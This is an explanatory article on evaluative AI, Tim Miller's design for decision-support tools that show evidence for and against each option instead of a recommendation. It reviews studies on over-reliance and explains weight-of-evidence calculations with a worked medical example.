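# Evaluative AI: giving people evidence without the AI's prediction

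## What does an evaluative AI system show, and what does it hold back?

Evaluative AI is a way of designing decision-support software, which helps people make decisions such as diagnosing a patient or judging a loan application. Most of these programs contain a model that predicts the right answer, and most show the user that prediction. An evaluative AI system shows evidence for and against each possible answer, usually hides the prediction, and lets the user decide. Researchers also call this approach hypothesis-driven support, where a hypothesis is one of the possible answers, such as a particular diagnosis.

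The idea grew out of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models and their outputs understandable to people. Decision-support systems in this field usually show a recommendation (the AI's prediction, offered to the user as the answer) together with reasons that justify it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos wrote in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people frequently accept an AI's suggestion when it is wrong, and that adding explanations doesn't appear to reduce the problem. Researchers had hoped that reading the reasons would help people catch bad recommendations.

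The name "evaluative AI" comes from the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argued that decision aids should help people test their own answers instead of giving them reasons to accept the system's. He posted a preprint in February 2023 and published the paper that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, adding "using Evaluative AI" to the title.

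Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, both with a record of excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what it thinks the right answer is, whether or not it is confident, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and for and against any alternatives you raise, but won't give you an answer. Current decision aids work like Bluster, and Miller wants them to work like Prudence. When he asked an audience of more than a hundred which friend they would choose, three people picked Bluster. They were choosing between imaginary friends, though, and Prudence leaves more of the work to you. Miller expects that people in experiments will choose less work and get worse results.

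### One skin lesion on five screens

Miller's example is a skin lesion on a patient's back. The patient reports that it itches and bleeds, and it has recently changed colour. The doctor has a magnified image of the lesion and seven possible diagnoses, which Miller took from a 2018 image-recognition challenge: melanoma, melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole), basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion. Suppose the AI model rates basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, as the most likely. Miller drew only the evaluative screen for this patient, but we can easily work out what the doctor would see under the other designs.

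The simplest form of decision support gives only a recommendation. The doctor sees the image, the notes and the program's diagnosis, basal cell carcinoma. If she already thought so, she feels surer, perhaps wrongly. If she had melanoma in mind, she learns only that the program's diagnosis differs from hers. She has to judge whether it is right this time from her own expertise and whatever she knows about the program's general accuracy.

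A recommendation with an explanation also gives reasons, such as that the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour, is scarred and sometimes bleeds. A common variant is the contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why basal cell carcinoma rather than melanoma?" Miller objects that explanations like this work as persuasion, because they list what supports the recommended diagnosis and what undermines the others, and leave out everything that points the other way. Not every system leaves this out. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, and the recommendation came with the features that counted against the predicted price as well as those that counted for it. But all the evidence concerned the price band the model predicted, so a participant who favoured another band got no evidence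 about it.

A delayed recommendation shows the doctor the same diagnosis and reasons, but later. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they get the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues built three versions. One hides the suggestion until the user clicks a button. Another requires the user to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, and then lets them revise it. The third shows a message that the AI is processing the image, and the user waits 30 seconds. The wait is meant to let people form their own guess and then check the explanation against it. Miller still classes delayed recommendations as Bluster, because only the timing changes.

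An explanation-only screen shows the doctor an explanation of the model's predicted diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this approach with pairs of meals in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* Participants had to say, for instance, which of two meals contained more fat, and the explanations were short facts such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". A participant who spotted the avocado in one of the pictures had nearly worked out the answer. The lesion is harder because the doctor might see bleeding and scarring listed on one side and itchiness on the other, without knowing which of the seven diagnoses the two lists are about.

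(Some papers file explanation-only under cognitive forcing, since it too withholds the answer in order to make people think. The difference matters for reading the experiments. Buçinca and colleagues held back the explanation along with the suggestion, and then showed both. Gajos and Mamykina showed the explanation at once and the suggestion never.)

The evaluative AI screen lists all seven diagnoses. In the mock-up from Miller's (2024) talk slides, *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, the program has set aside the unlikely ones and put three in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The doctor picks one to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, one column lists the evidence for it (the location, colour, scarring and bleeding) and another lists the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). She can then do the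 same for melanoma. The slides show the screen twice, and the second time the same seven findings appear in a different order, with the asymmetric shape and the colour change at the top. Presumably the doctor would see this second version after switching to another diagnosis, since what a finding counts towards depends on which diagnosis she is testing.

Miller's screen was a drawing, and he chose the three diagnoses in bold for illustration. He says in a footnote that a real system would be unlikely to end up with those three, because actinic keratosis is quite different from the other two. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) has since described a working software package and web demonstration that show positive and negative evidence for different skin-cancer diagnoses.

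Neither explanation-only nor evaluative AI tells the user what the model predicts, so the two are easy to confuse. An explanation-only screen shows evidence about only the option the model chose, and the user has to guess which option that is. An evaluative screen has labelled evidence about every option, and the user chooses what to look at. Le and colleagues built both from the same model of house prices, which allows a direct comparison. Their explanation-only group saw how six features of a house, such as its age and location, bore on the price band the model had predicted, without being told which band it was. Their evaluative group saw how the same six features bore on each of the low, medium and high price bands.

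### How much is really withheld

Miller leaves some room for recommendations. He writes in the introduction to his paper that evaluative AI tools do not provide them, but where he sets out the framework in detail, he writes that evaluative AI "does not (necessarily) provide recommendations". The second wording fits his proposals better. In one, the program waits until the user has chosen an answer and then, if it disagrees strongly enough, prompts the user to consider the answers it rates most likely. In another, it shows a probability for every option, although Miller warns that people may fixate on the top one just as they do on a recommendation.

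Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a hybrid system that shows a recommendation and also lets the user explore alternative interpretations. They tested it alongside a purely hypothesis-driven version with no recommendation. Since a system can let users explore hypotheses with or without a recommendation, it is worth checking what a study showed its users before treating its results as evidence about evaluative AI.

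Even when the program names no answer, it reveals a good deal about the model's predictions. A doctor who sees three of seven diagnoses in bold learns that the model rates the other four as unlikely. If the true diagnosis is one of those four, the bold type has steered her away from it, even though the program recommended nothing. Miller accepts this in exchange for a shorter list. He suggests, for example, keeping every option whose probability is close enough to the highest, and perhaps hiding the probabilities.

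Users can sometimes work out the hidden prediction from the evidence they are shown. Le and colleagues measured evidence by its weight, the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the model starts with no preference among the options, their method predicts the option with the largest total weight, so a user can find the prediction by adding up the weights for each option. An evaluative system therefore withholds only the explicit statement of its prediction, which users could otherwise accept without looking at anything else.

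Miller proposes the design for medium- and high-stakes decisions that a human is accountable for and that come up rarely enough to leave time to explore the options. He thinks Bluster can be useful for low-stakes decisions or when time is short.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Whether any of these screens helps is a question for experiments, and most of the experiments use the same few measures. The first two are rates of error in following the AI:

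$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the AI is wrong and the person gives the same wrong answer}}{\text{cases where the AI is wrong}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the AI is right and the person gives a different answer}}{\text{cases where the AI is right}}$$

For example, a doctor might see ten lesions, each with a recommendation from the AI. The AI is right on seven, and she rejects its diagnosis on one of those, so her under-reliance is 1/7, or 14%. The AI is wrong on the other three, and she follows it on two, so her over-reliance is 2/3, or 67%.

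Suppose a new screen makes her more sceptical of the AI, whether it is right or wrong. She now follows it on only one of the three wrong cases, which halves her over-reliance to 33%, but also on only four of the seven right cases, which raises her under-reliance from 14% to 43%. With the old screen she got six diagnoses right, or seven if she found the true answer in the one case where she rejected a wrong recommendation. With the new screen she gets at most six. A study that reported only over-reliance would favour the worse screen. Studies therefore need to report both rates, but often they don't. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure, but only 8 did so for under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that appropriate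 reliance requires avoiding both errors at the same time, whereas past research often looked at them separately.

The rates need careful interpretation because a person can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. With seven diagnoses on offer, a doctor can reject an incorrect diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma and then incorrectly choose melanoma. Buçinca and colleagues counted these cases separately, as human error. Le and colleagues are less clear. They define over-reliance in words as making the same decision as the model when the model is wrong, but their formula counts every case in which the person and the model are both wrong. If the model predicts a low house price, the person says medium and the correct answer is high, the case counts as over-reliance under the formula but not under the written definition.

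A person who over-relies on an AI in a particular case isn't necessarily foolish. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following that AI every time is sensible, but on the rare occasion when it errs, the person's agreement counts as over-reliance. The paper instead calls reliance appropriate when the person follows an AI that could be *expected* to do better than they would. That seems like the right standard for judging people, but it is harder to apply, because someone has to work out what the person could reasonably have expected, and most experiments grade by outcomes.

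The third measure, the Brier score, takes into account how sure people are. Le and colleagues had participants spread 100 points over the three price bands according to how likely each seemed, and then computed

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability that the person gave to their own answer, *o* is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the average runs over all *N* cases. Lower is better. Being 90% sure and right costs 0.01, and being 90% sure and wrong costs 0.81. Being 60% sure and wrong costs 0.36, so the score is gentler on people who knew they might be mistaken.

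This version of the score uses only the probability of the chosen answer, so it can rank a less knowledgeable person higher. Someone who knows nothing about house prices, puts a third on each of the three bands and is right a third of the time averages 0.22. Someone who is 60% sure every time and right 60% of the time knows more but gets a worse average, 0.24. Adding up the squared gaps for all three bands would rank them correctly, at 0.67 for the first person and 0.56 for the second, if the second splits the remaining points evenly. A small difference in this kind of Brier score is therefore better evidence of how well confidence matches correctness than of who makes better decisions.

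### Reliance on an answer nobody saw

The two reliance rates make most sense when the person has seen the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation, and a person can't follow a recommendation they haven't seen. Le and colleagues acknowledge that in their explanation-only and evaluative groups they are measuring agreement, meaning whether the participant's answer matched a prediction the participant could not see. They still report the results under the headings of over-reliance and under-reliance, so the distinction is easy to miss.

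Suppose the model wrongly favours basal cell carcinoma, and a doctor using the evaluative screen also diagnoses basal cell carcinoma. The evidence on the screen may have led her to that diagnosis, or the lesion may simply look like a basal cell carcinoma and she would have made the same diagnosis without the computer. Both cases count equally towards the over-reliance rate.

Visible recommendations raise a milder form of the same problem. Researchers usually address this by asking for the person's answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did, and then checking whether the person switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that you cannot infer reliance when the two answers match, so only the cases where they differ are informative.

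An evaluative system gives no advice to switch to, but a researcher could still ask people for an answer before showing them the evidence, then see whether they move towards the hidden prediction. The researcher could also add a control group that decides with no AI help. If 50% of people in that group make the same mistakes as the model, and 55% of people with the evaluative screen do, then the screen doesn't explain most of that 55%. Le and colleagues had no such control group, so their figures for the two groups with hidden predictions don't separate the screen's effect from mistakes people would have made without it.

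## Why might people judge better without the AI's answer?

The argument for hiding an AI's recommendation is that people who see an answer tend to stop working on the question, and adding an explanation doesn't get them started again. The benefit isn't obvious, because someone who sees both the recommendation and the reasons for it has more information than someone who sees only the reasons, and can always ignore the recommendation. Experiments give the argument some support, though the results seem to depend a good deal on how easily people can check the explanation.

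### Explanations that raise agreement

Many studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, so an explanation could appear to help even if it only persuaded people to agree.

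Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with around 100 in each group. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 practice questions for the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set, and in pilot studies unaided people scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. The AI scored 65% on the law questions, and people scored 67%.

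One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommended answer, and for law questions, short written arguments. Participants earned more for accurate answers and learned after each item whether they had been right.

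People who saw the recommendation and the confidence figure got 89% of the beer reviews right, better than the unaided group (82%) and the AI (84%). Those who also saw an explanation got 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the law questions either. But on beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people agree more with the AI whether or not it was right, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

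The book reviews gave the opposite result. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, and learned to discount its advice after seeing a few. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions.

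The finding that explanations hurt when the AI was wrong rests on only 15 items. The AI was right on 84% of 50 reviews and 65% of 20 law questions, so it was wrong on eight reviews and seven law questions. A different 15 items might have produced a different result.

Better explanations didn't help much, so poor explanations are probably not the main problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand for some of the review groups, but those groups were no more accurate than groups shown phrases picked by software. Participants' comments suggest that few people used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among sampled participants who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them this way. Some used the highlights to read faster.

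One group in the experiment saw something close to an evaluative screen, with words highlighted as evidence for both the positive and the negative answer, but they also saw the recommendation. In the pilot study, this format led to less over-reliance than explaining only the recommended answer, but in the main study it didn't make people significantly more accurate. It seems that evidence for both sides can make people more sceptical without helping them find the right answer, at least while they can still see the recommendation.

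Bansal and colleagues thought that showing the recommendation at the start might be part of the problem, because it left people little chance to reason independently. They suggested that an AI could instead summarise the best evidence for every option and make no firm prediction, an idea that Miller later named. They also warned that people would probably lose the time a ready answer saves.

### Radiologists and circuit boards

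The most encouraging results for explained recommendations come from professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest X-rays each and asked whether a lung lesion was visible. Every radiologist saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 flagged a possible lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap (or saliency map), which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's prediction.

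The radiologists with heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw only the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of X-rays with lesions and the share of clear X-rays that the radiologist got right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) relies on this difference of 4.7 percentage points. The paper defends post hoc explanations, which approximate a model's reasoning after the fact, against critics who say that such explanations don't help users and may make over-reliance worse.

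With heatmaps, the radiologists followed correct predictions more often (82.1% of the time, up from 72.4%) but overruled wrong ones less often (50.8%, down from 57.7%), so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose. The rise in over-reliance contradicts Senoner and colleagues' summary of their findings, which Hatherley and colleagues also quote. It says that experts with explanations followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong.

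The heatmaps still helped overall. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so a typical radiologist with heatmaps gained about four correct answers by following correct predictions and lost about a third of one by following wrong ones. The rise in over-reliance was measured on only those five images, so it might be chance. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms.

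This looks a lot like the beer reviews. The explanation apparently raised agreement with the AI whether the AI was right or wrong, and that helped because the radiologists had been rejecting more than a quarter of its correct predictions. A hospital might reasonably want such a system, but the 4.7 points are not evidence that heatmaps help doctors catch the AI's errors.

A second experiment, at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, gives better evidence of that. Senoner and colleagues asked 48 workers to look for defects in 200 photographs of circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of the AI's correct predictions and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones. Workers with only a score followed 93.5% and overruled 86.4%. Balanced accuracy was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without, and the workers with heatmaps took no longer, at about five seconds per board. Here too the AI made only about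 five mistakes, but both kinds of error fell. People can sometimes use an explanation to tell good recommendations from bad ones, even when they can see the recommendation.

The workers could check the heatmap at a glance, which is a likely reason for the difference. They had a photograph of a faultless board for comparison, so they could see whether a component was missing where the heatmap marked a spot. A radiologist looking at a marked patch of lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Neither experiment included people who worked unaided or who saw the heatmap without the score, so we don't know whether the workers or the radiologists would have done better without the AI's answer.

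### Control, and how people decide

Miller thinks much of the harm to people's judgment comes from the recommendation itself. He argues that it takes control away from the person deciding and doesn't fit the way people make decisions.

He uses "control" to mean the ability to choose which options to get feedback on. If the program suggests basal cell carcinoma but the skin-lesion patient's doctor suspects melanoma, she can't ask it for the evidence for melanoma. She can only accept the program's answer or carry on by herself.

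But a doctor who controls what she looks at may look only at the diagnosis she already favours. If she opens only melanoma, Miller's screen will at least show her the findings against it, though she may not read them.

Miller's argument about how people decide starts from abductive reasoning, which means forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how likely they are. He takes a five-step version from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. You observe something surprising, think of possible causes, look for evidence for or against each, choose the one that fits best, and revise your conclusion if you find new evidence. A doctor does this when she notices that a skin lesion has changed colour, thinks of melanoma and carcinoma, and examines the lesion for signs of each.

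When the program recommends a diagnosis of carcinoma, the doctor has to work out why it chose that, as well as what is wrong with the patient. The reason it chose carcinoma is a fact about the software, such as that the model may have responded to the scarring or to a shadow in the photograph. Miller complains that explainable AI mostly helps doctors understand the software, when they need help understanding the patient.

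In practice she can't entirely separate the two questions, because the evidence on an evaluative screen also comes from a model. If the screen lists itchiness as evidence against carcinoma and that seems odd to her, she is wondering about the software again.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues reached a similar account of decision-making by studying experts. In their Data/Frame theory, a *frame* is a person's working idea of what is going on, and the *data* are the person's observations and what they infer from them. The frame guides what the person looks for next, and they adjust it based on what they find. According to Miller, who builds evaluative AI on this theory, people first use intuition to narrow the problem to a few likely options, then look for evidence on each in turn. Good decision makers look for evidence against each option as well as for it.

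He worries most about fixation, in which a person looks for evidence to support one hypothesis and doesn't consider others. Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, studied this in doctors training in anaesthesiology as they managed simulated emergencies. She describes some who stuck to one diagnosis despite mounting signs that it was wrong. She also describes the opposite failure, "diagnostic vagabonding", in which a doctor jumps from one diagnosis to the next without treating or testing any of them thoroughly.

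Miller reports Rudolph's finding that residents who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and that those who kept an open mind about all the options did not do much better. The residents who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it. Rudolph attributes the failures to limits in reflection and communication rather than gaps in technical knowledge.

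This is good support for showing people the evidence against their favourite answer, but weaker support for hiding a recommendation. The residents had no AI, and a doctor who did could in principle treat its recommendation as her early conclusion and test it. The residents also weren't assigned to a way of thinking, so those who tested their first idea may have been better doctors to begin with. Samples in this line of research are small too. A later theory of problem solving, summarised in *From the Archives*, drew on data from 39 anaesthesia residents treating a simulated patient with a breathing problem.

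Designers of evaluative AI also need to consider diagnostic vagabonding, because a screen that lists seven diagnoses, with evidence about each, makes it very easy to wander from one to another.

### Why intuition isn't the enemy

A lot of advice about decision-making tells people to avoid jumping to conclusions. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Several researchers, including Buçinca and Gajos, have blamed System 1 for people's failure to engage with explanations. If they are right, it would be natural to design decision aids that suppress intuition and make people reason step by step.

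Miller thinks this would be a mistake, partly because expert intuition is often very good. He cites a study by Coderre and colleagues (2003) in which intuition clearly outperformed systematic hypothesis testing in diagnosing gastroenterology cases. In Klein's account, intuition also produces an expert's list of plausible options, so a system that overrides it discards much of what the expert knows.

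He also doubts some of the evidence against intuition. Schulze and Hertwig (2021) argue that many well-known biases result partly from how psychologists run experiments. Participants typically read a description of a situation and make a single judgement about it. Many of the biases become less common when people can practise, get feedback and gather information for themselves, as people who use decision aids at work often can.

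Miller points out that the studies in which people ignored explanations mostly used members of the public making low-stakes decisions, and that experts with more to lose may behave differently. This is a fair point, but it also weakens his own argument, because those studies are much of the reason to think that explained recommendations don't work. If experts do engage with explanations, there is less for evaluative AI to fix.

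### The cost of checking

Another explanation of over-reliance is based on effort and doesn't depend on a theory of how experts think. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people check an AI's answer when checking is worth the effort. Someone with a recommendation can do the task alone, check the recommendation, or just accept it. Accepting it is easiest but sometimes gives the wrong answer. People weigh the effort and likely result of each option, usually without being aware of it.

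On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier, and often it doesn't. For example, if you have to estimate the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list is about as hard as making your own estimate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test the idea in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

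The first study varied the size of the maze. On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance, presumably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes (25 by 25) either. On large ones (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more answers right.

The next study made the explanation harder to use. Participants got the same route in words ("left, up, right, up" and so on) and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route highlighted, and did no better than people who got no explanation.

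The researchers then made the AI's mistakes more obvious. In one version, the highlighted route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw it, and each got just three wrong suggestions, so the true rate may not be zero.

In the fourth study, people also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The last study measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. These amounts were small, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most, but the differences were in the direction the theory predicts.

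Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account explains why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. The reviews may have been too easy for people to need help, and the explanations for the law questions may have been too hard to follow. This is plausible, and it would also explain why heatmaps worked so well on circuit boards. But it doesn't account for the opposite effects explanations had on book and beer reviews when the AI was wrong, since the two take about the same effort to read.

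The mazes are also an unusually favourable case. Anyone who follows the AI's route into a wall knows that the AI is wrong. Most explanations in medicine or lending don't reveal errors so clearly. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to explanations that are incomplete or of lower quality.

### What each account implies about hiding the answer

Vasconcelos and colleagues always showed the AI's suggestion, so we have to infer what their account implies about hiding it. A user who can't see a recommendation can't accept it without checking. Hiding it should therefore reduce over-reliance whether the underlying problem is fixation or effort, so we can't tell which explanation is right from an experiment that finds only this reduction.

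The two accounts differ more over what people will do without the AI's answer. If Miller is right, people will use the evidence because it helps with something they were already trying to do. If the effort account is right, hiding the answer doesn't make the evidence easier to read. Some people will read it because they have no easier way to get a good answer. Others will look for a new shortcut, such as going with their first impression or choosing the diagnosis with the longest list of supporting findings. A shortcut would be tempting in Miller's mock-up, where a doctor who read everything about the three most likely diagnoses would go through 21 entries, three times as many as for a single diagnosis.

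They also disagree about explanations that are easy to check. In the maze where the route changed colour, people saw the wrong recommendation and rejected it every time, so hiding it couldn't have reduced over-reliance any further. Seeing a recommendation therefore doesn't automatically make people fixate on it. Miller could reply that fixation is mainly a danger when the evidence is ambiguous, and that a skin lesion, unlike a maze, often has no decisive test.

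The sharpest disagreement is probably about stakes. If people over-rely because checking isn't worth the trouble, they should check more carefully when a mistake would be serious, and hiding the answer should matter less. But Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions in particular. Rudolph's study gives him some support. Her residents were trained doctors managing what looked like a medical crisis, yet some of them still fixated, and it's hard to believe they thought checking wasn't worth the trouble.

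An experiment could test this by varying how much people are paid for correct answers and showing the recommendation to only one of two groups. If the difference in over-reliance between the groups disappeared as pay rose, effort would be the better explanation. If the difference remained even when people had a strong incentive to check, that would favour Miller's explanation.

### The objections Miller accepts

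The most obvious objection is that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. Miller himself calls this "a very real risk", but he replies that evaluative AI gives people more control and supports a process they would follow naturally, whereas recommendations disrupt it.

That answer depends on a theory drawn from studies of experts. An experienced dermatologist who looks at a lesion will have a diagnosis in mind and may well want to test it, but a medical student may have no idea where to begin. The student has much less of a natural reasoning process to support, and could find a list of evidence about seven diseases more confusing than helpful.

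Miller also accepts that the extra work will probably make people like evaluative AI less, as Buçinca and colleagues found with cognitive forcing. One strength of a recommendation is that it gives people less to think about. But he argues that a well-designed evaluative system can still save work compared with no decision support, for example by listing only the likely options and making the most important evidence easy to reach. Beyond that, he thinks we may have to accept extra effort to get better decisions.

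Most users will be comparing evaluative AI with a program that gives them an answer, not with having no decision support. Such a program is less work to use, and if the AI is much more accurate than the person using it, accepting its answers may also lead to fewer mistakes.

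## How can a system give evidence for and against without naming an answer?

Miller drew his skin-lesion screen by hand and put itchiness in the "against" column just as an example. A working system has to compute which column each finding belongs in, usually with the same sort of model that would otherwise make a recommendation. Its designer also has to decide which options to show and how to display the evidence. These choices affect how easily a user can work out the answer that the system doesn't show.

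### Choosing the options

If there are only a few options, a system can offer all of them. Le and colleagues gave their evaluative group a drop-down list of the three price bands. The skin-cancer website in *Visual Evaluative AI* lets the user pick any of seven diagnoses.

Longer lists need trimming. Miller's suggestion of keeping the options that the model rates nearly as likely as its favourite is easy to program, but it ignores how serious each option is. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of melanoma before anyone examines the lesion, and the findings multiply the odds by five. The chance of melanoma is now about 9%. If the leading diagnosis stands at 60%, a rule that keeps everything at least half as likely will drop melanoma, even though the findings support it and missing it could be fatal. A designer could keep dangerous diagnoses on the list whatever their probability. (Prediction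 sets, which are short lists that contain the right option with a stated probability, are a more formal way to trim.)

Miller also suggests the reverse, where the doctor marks the findings she thinks are important and the program shows which diagnoses they support or undermine.

### Weight of evidence

Le and colleagues and *Visual Evaluative AI* both use a measure called weight of evidence. The idea goes back to Peirce, whose account of abductive reasoning Miller uses, and the statistician I. J. Good later popularised it. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposed using it to explain the predictions of AI models. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) developed a version for models with many features and many possible answers.

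The weight comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* once you have observed *x*:

$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(x)}$$

The same rule holds for "not *h*", meaning that one of the other options is true. Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of $P(x)$:

$$\frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(\text{not } h \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)} \times \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)}$$

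The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. So the left side is the odds of *h* after seeing *x*, and the last fraction is the odds before. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log \text{odds after} = \log \text{odds before} + \text{woe}(h \mid x), \qquad \text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

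A positive weight means that *x* is more probable when *h* is true, so *x* is evidence for *h*. The weight is negative if *x* is more probable when *h* is false, and zero if *x* is equally probable either way. For example, if fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, its weight for flu is ln 2, or about 0.69.

One example in a user study by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues was a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Before the model used any of an article's features, its log odds for "world" news were −1.09, a probability of about 25%. The article's features had a total weight of 5.69, which raised the log odds to 4.60, a probability of 99%.

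Most people don't think in logarithms, so the researchers also gave a verbal scale:

| Label | Weight (natural log) | How many times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| decisive | above 4.61 | more than 100 |
| strong | between 2.3 and 4.61 | between 10 and 100 |
| substantial | between 1.15 and 2.3 | between 3 and 10 |
| not worth mentioning | below 1.15 | less than 3 |

Negative weights get the same labels, but for evidence against, so the scale has seven steps with a neutral one in the middle. The cut-offs are rules of thumb and use natural logarithms, although the same tutorial gives the logarithm of 2 as 0.30, its base-10 value. Using base-10 weights with this table would make all the evidence look less than half as strong as it is.

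### A worked example

Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C, which are equally likely at the start. The doctor makes two findings. Finding 1 occurs in 60% of patients with A, 30% of those with B and 10% of those with C. Finding 2 occurs in 20%, 50% and 20%, respectively. Among patients with the same disease, having one finding makes the other no more or less likely.

To get the weight of finding 1 for A, we compare 0.6 with the probability of the finding if A is false. B and C are equally likely, so that probability is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.2. The weight is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 = 1.10. The other weights work the same way:

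| Disease | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Sum | Probability given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.10 | −0.56 | 0.54 | 41% |
| B | −0.15 | +0.92 | 0.76 | 52% |
| C | −1.50 | −0.56 | −2.06 | 7% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The chance of seeing both findings is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 under A, 0.15 under B and 0.02 under C, and dividing each by their total gives the probabilities.

An evaluative screen would show the weights for each finding as bars and hide the last column. But a doctor who adds up the bars gets 0.76 for B and 0.54 for A, which reveals the model's hidden prediction, B. She may not even need to add them up, since B has nearly as much in its favour as A and much less against it.

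Le and colleagues more or less taught participants to work out the unstated answer from the evidence. In a practice question for the explanation-only group, they went through the bars for one house and explained that the hidden prediction couldn't be "high" or "low", so it had to be "medium", which was also the correct answer. The evaluative group saw that every feature of the same house supported "medium" and read that they could therefore choose it with confidence.

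The doctor can't always work out the prediction from the bars, because they don't show how common each disease is. If A were twice as common as either B or C, the model would predict A with a probability of 59%, even though B's bars would still add up to slightly more than A's (0.55 against 0.54).

### Why the sum is only approximate

Adding the weights of separate findings can also give wrong totals. The probability of both findings is 0.12 if the patient has A, and 0.085 if she doesn't (the average of 0.15 for B and 0.02 for C). The exact weight of the two findings for A is ln(0.12/0.085) = 0.35, not the 0.54 in the table. For C it is −1.91 instead of −2.06. B's total is exact because finding 2 is equally common in A and C.

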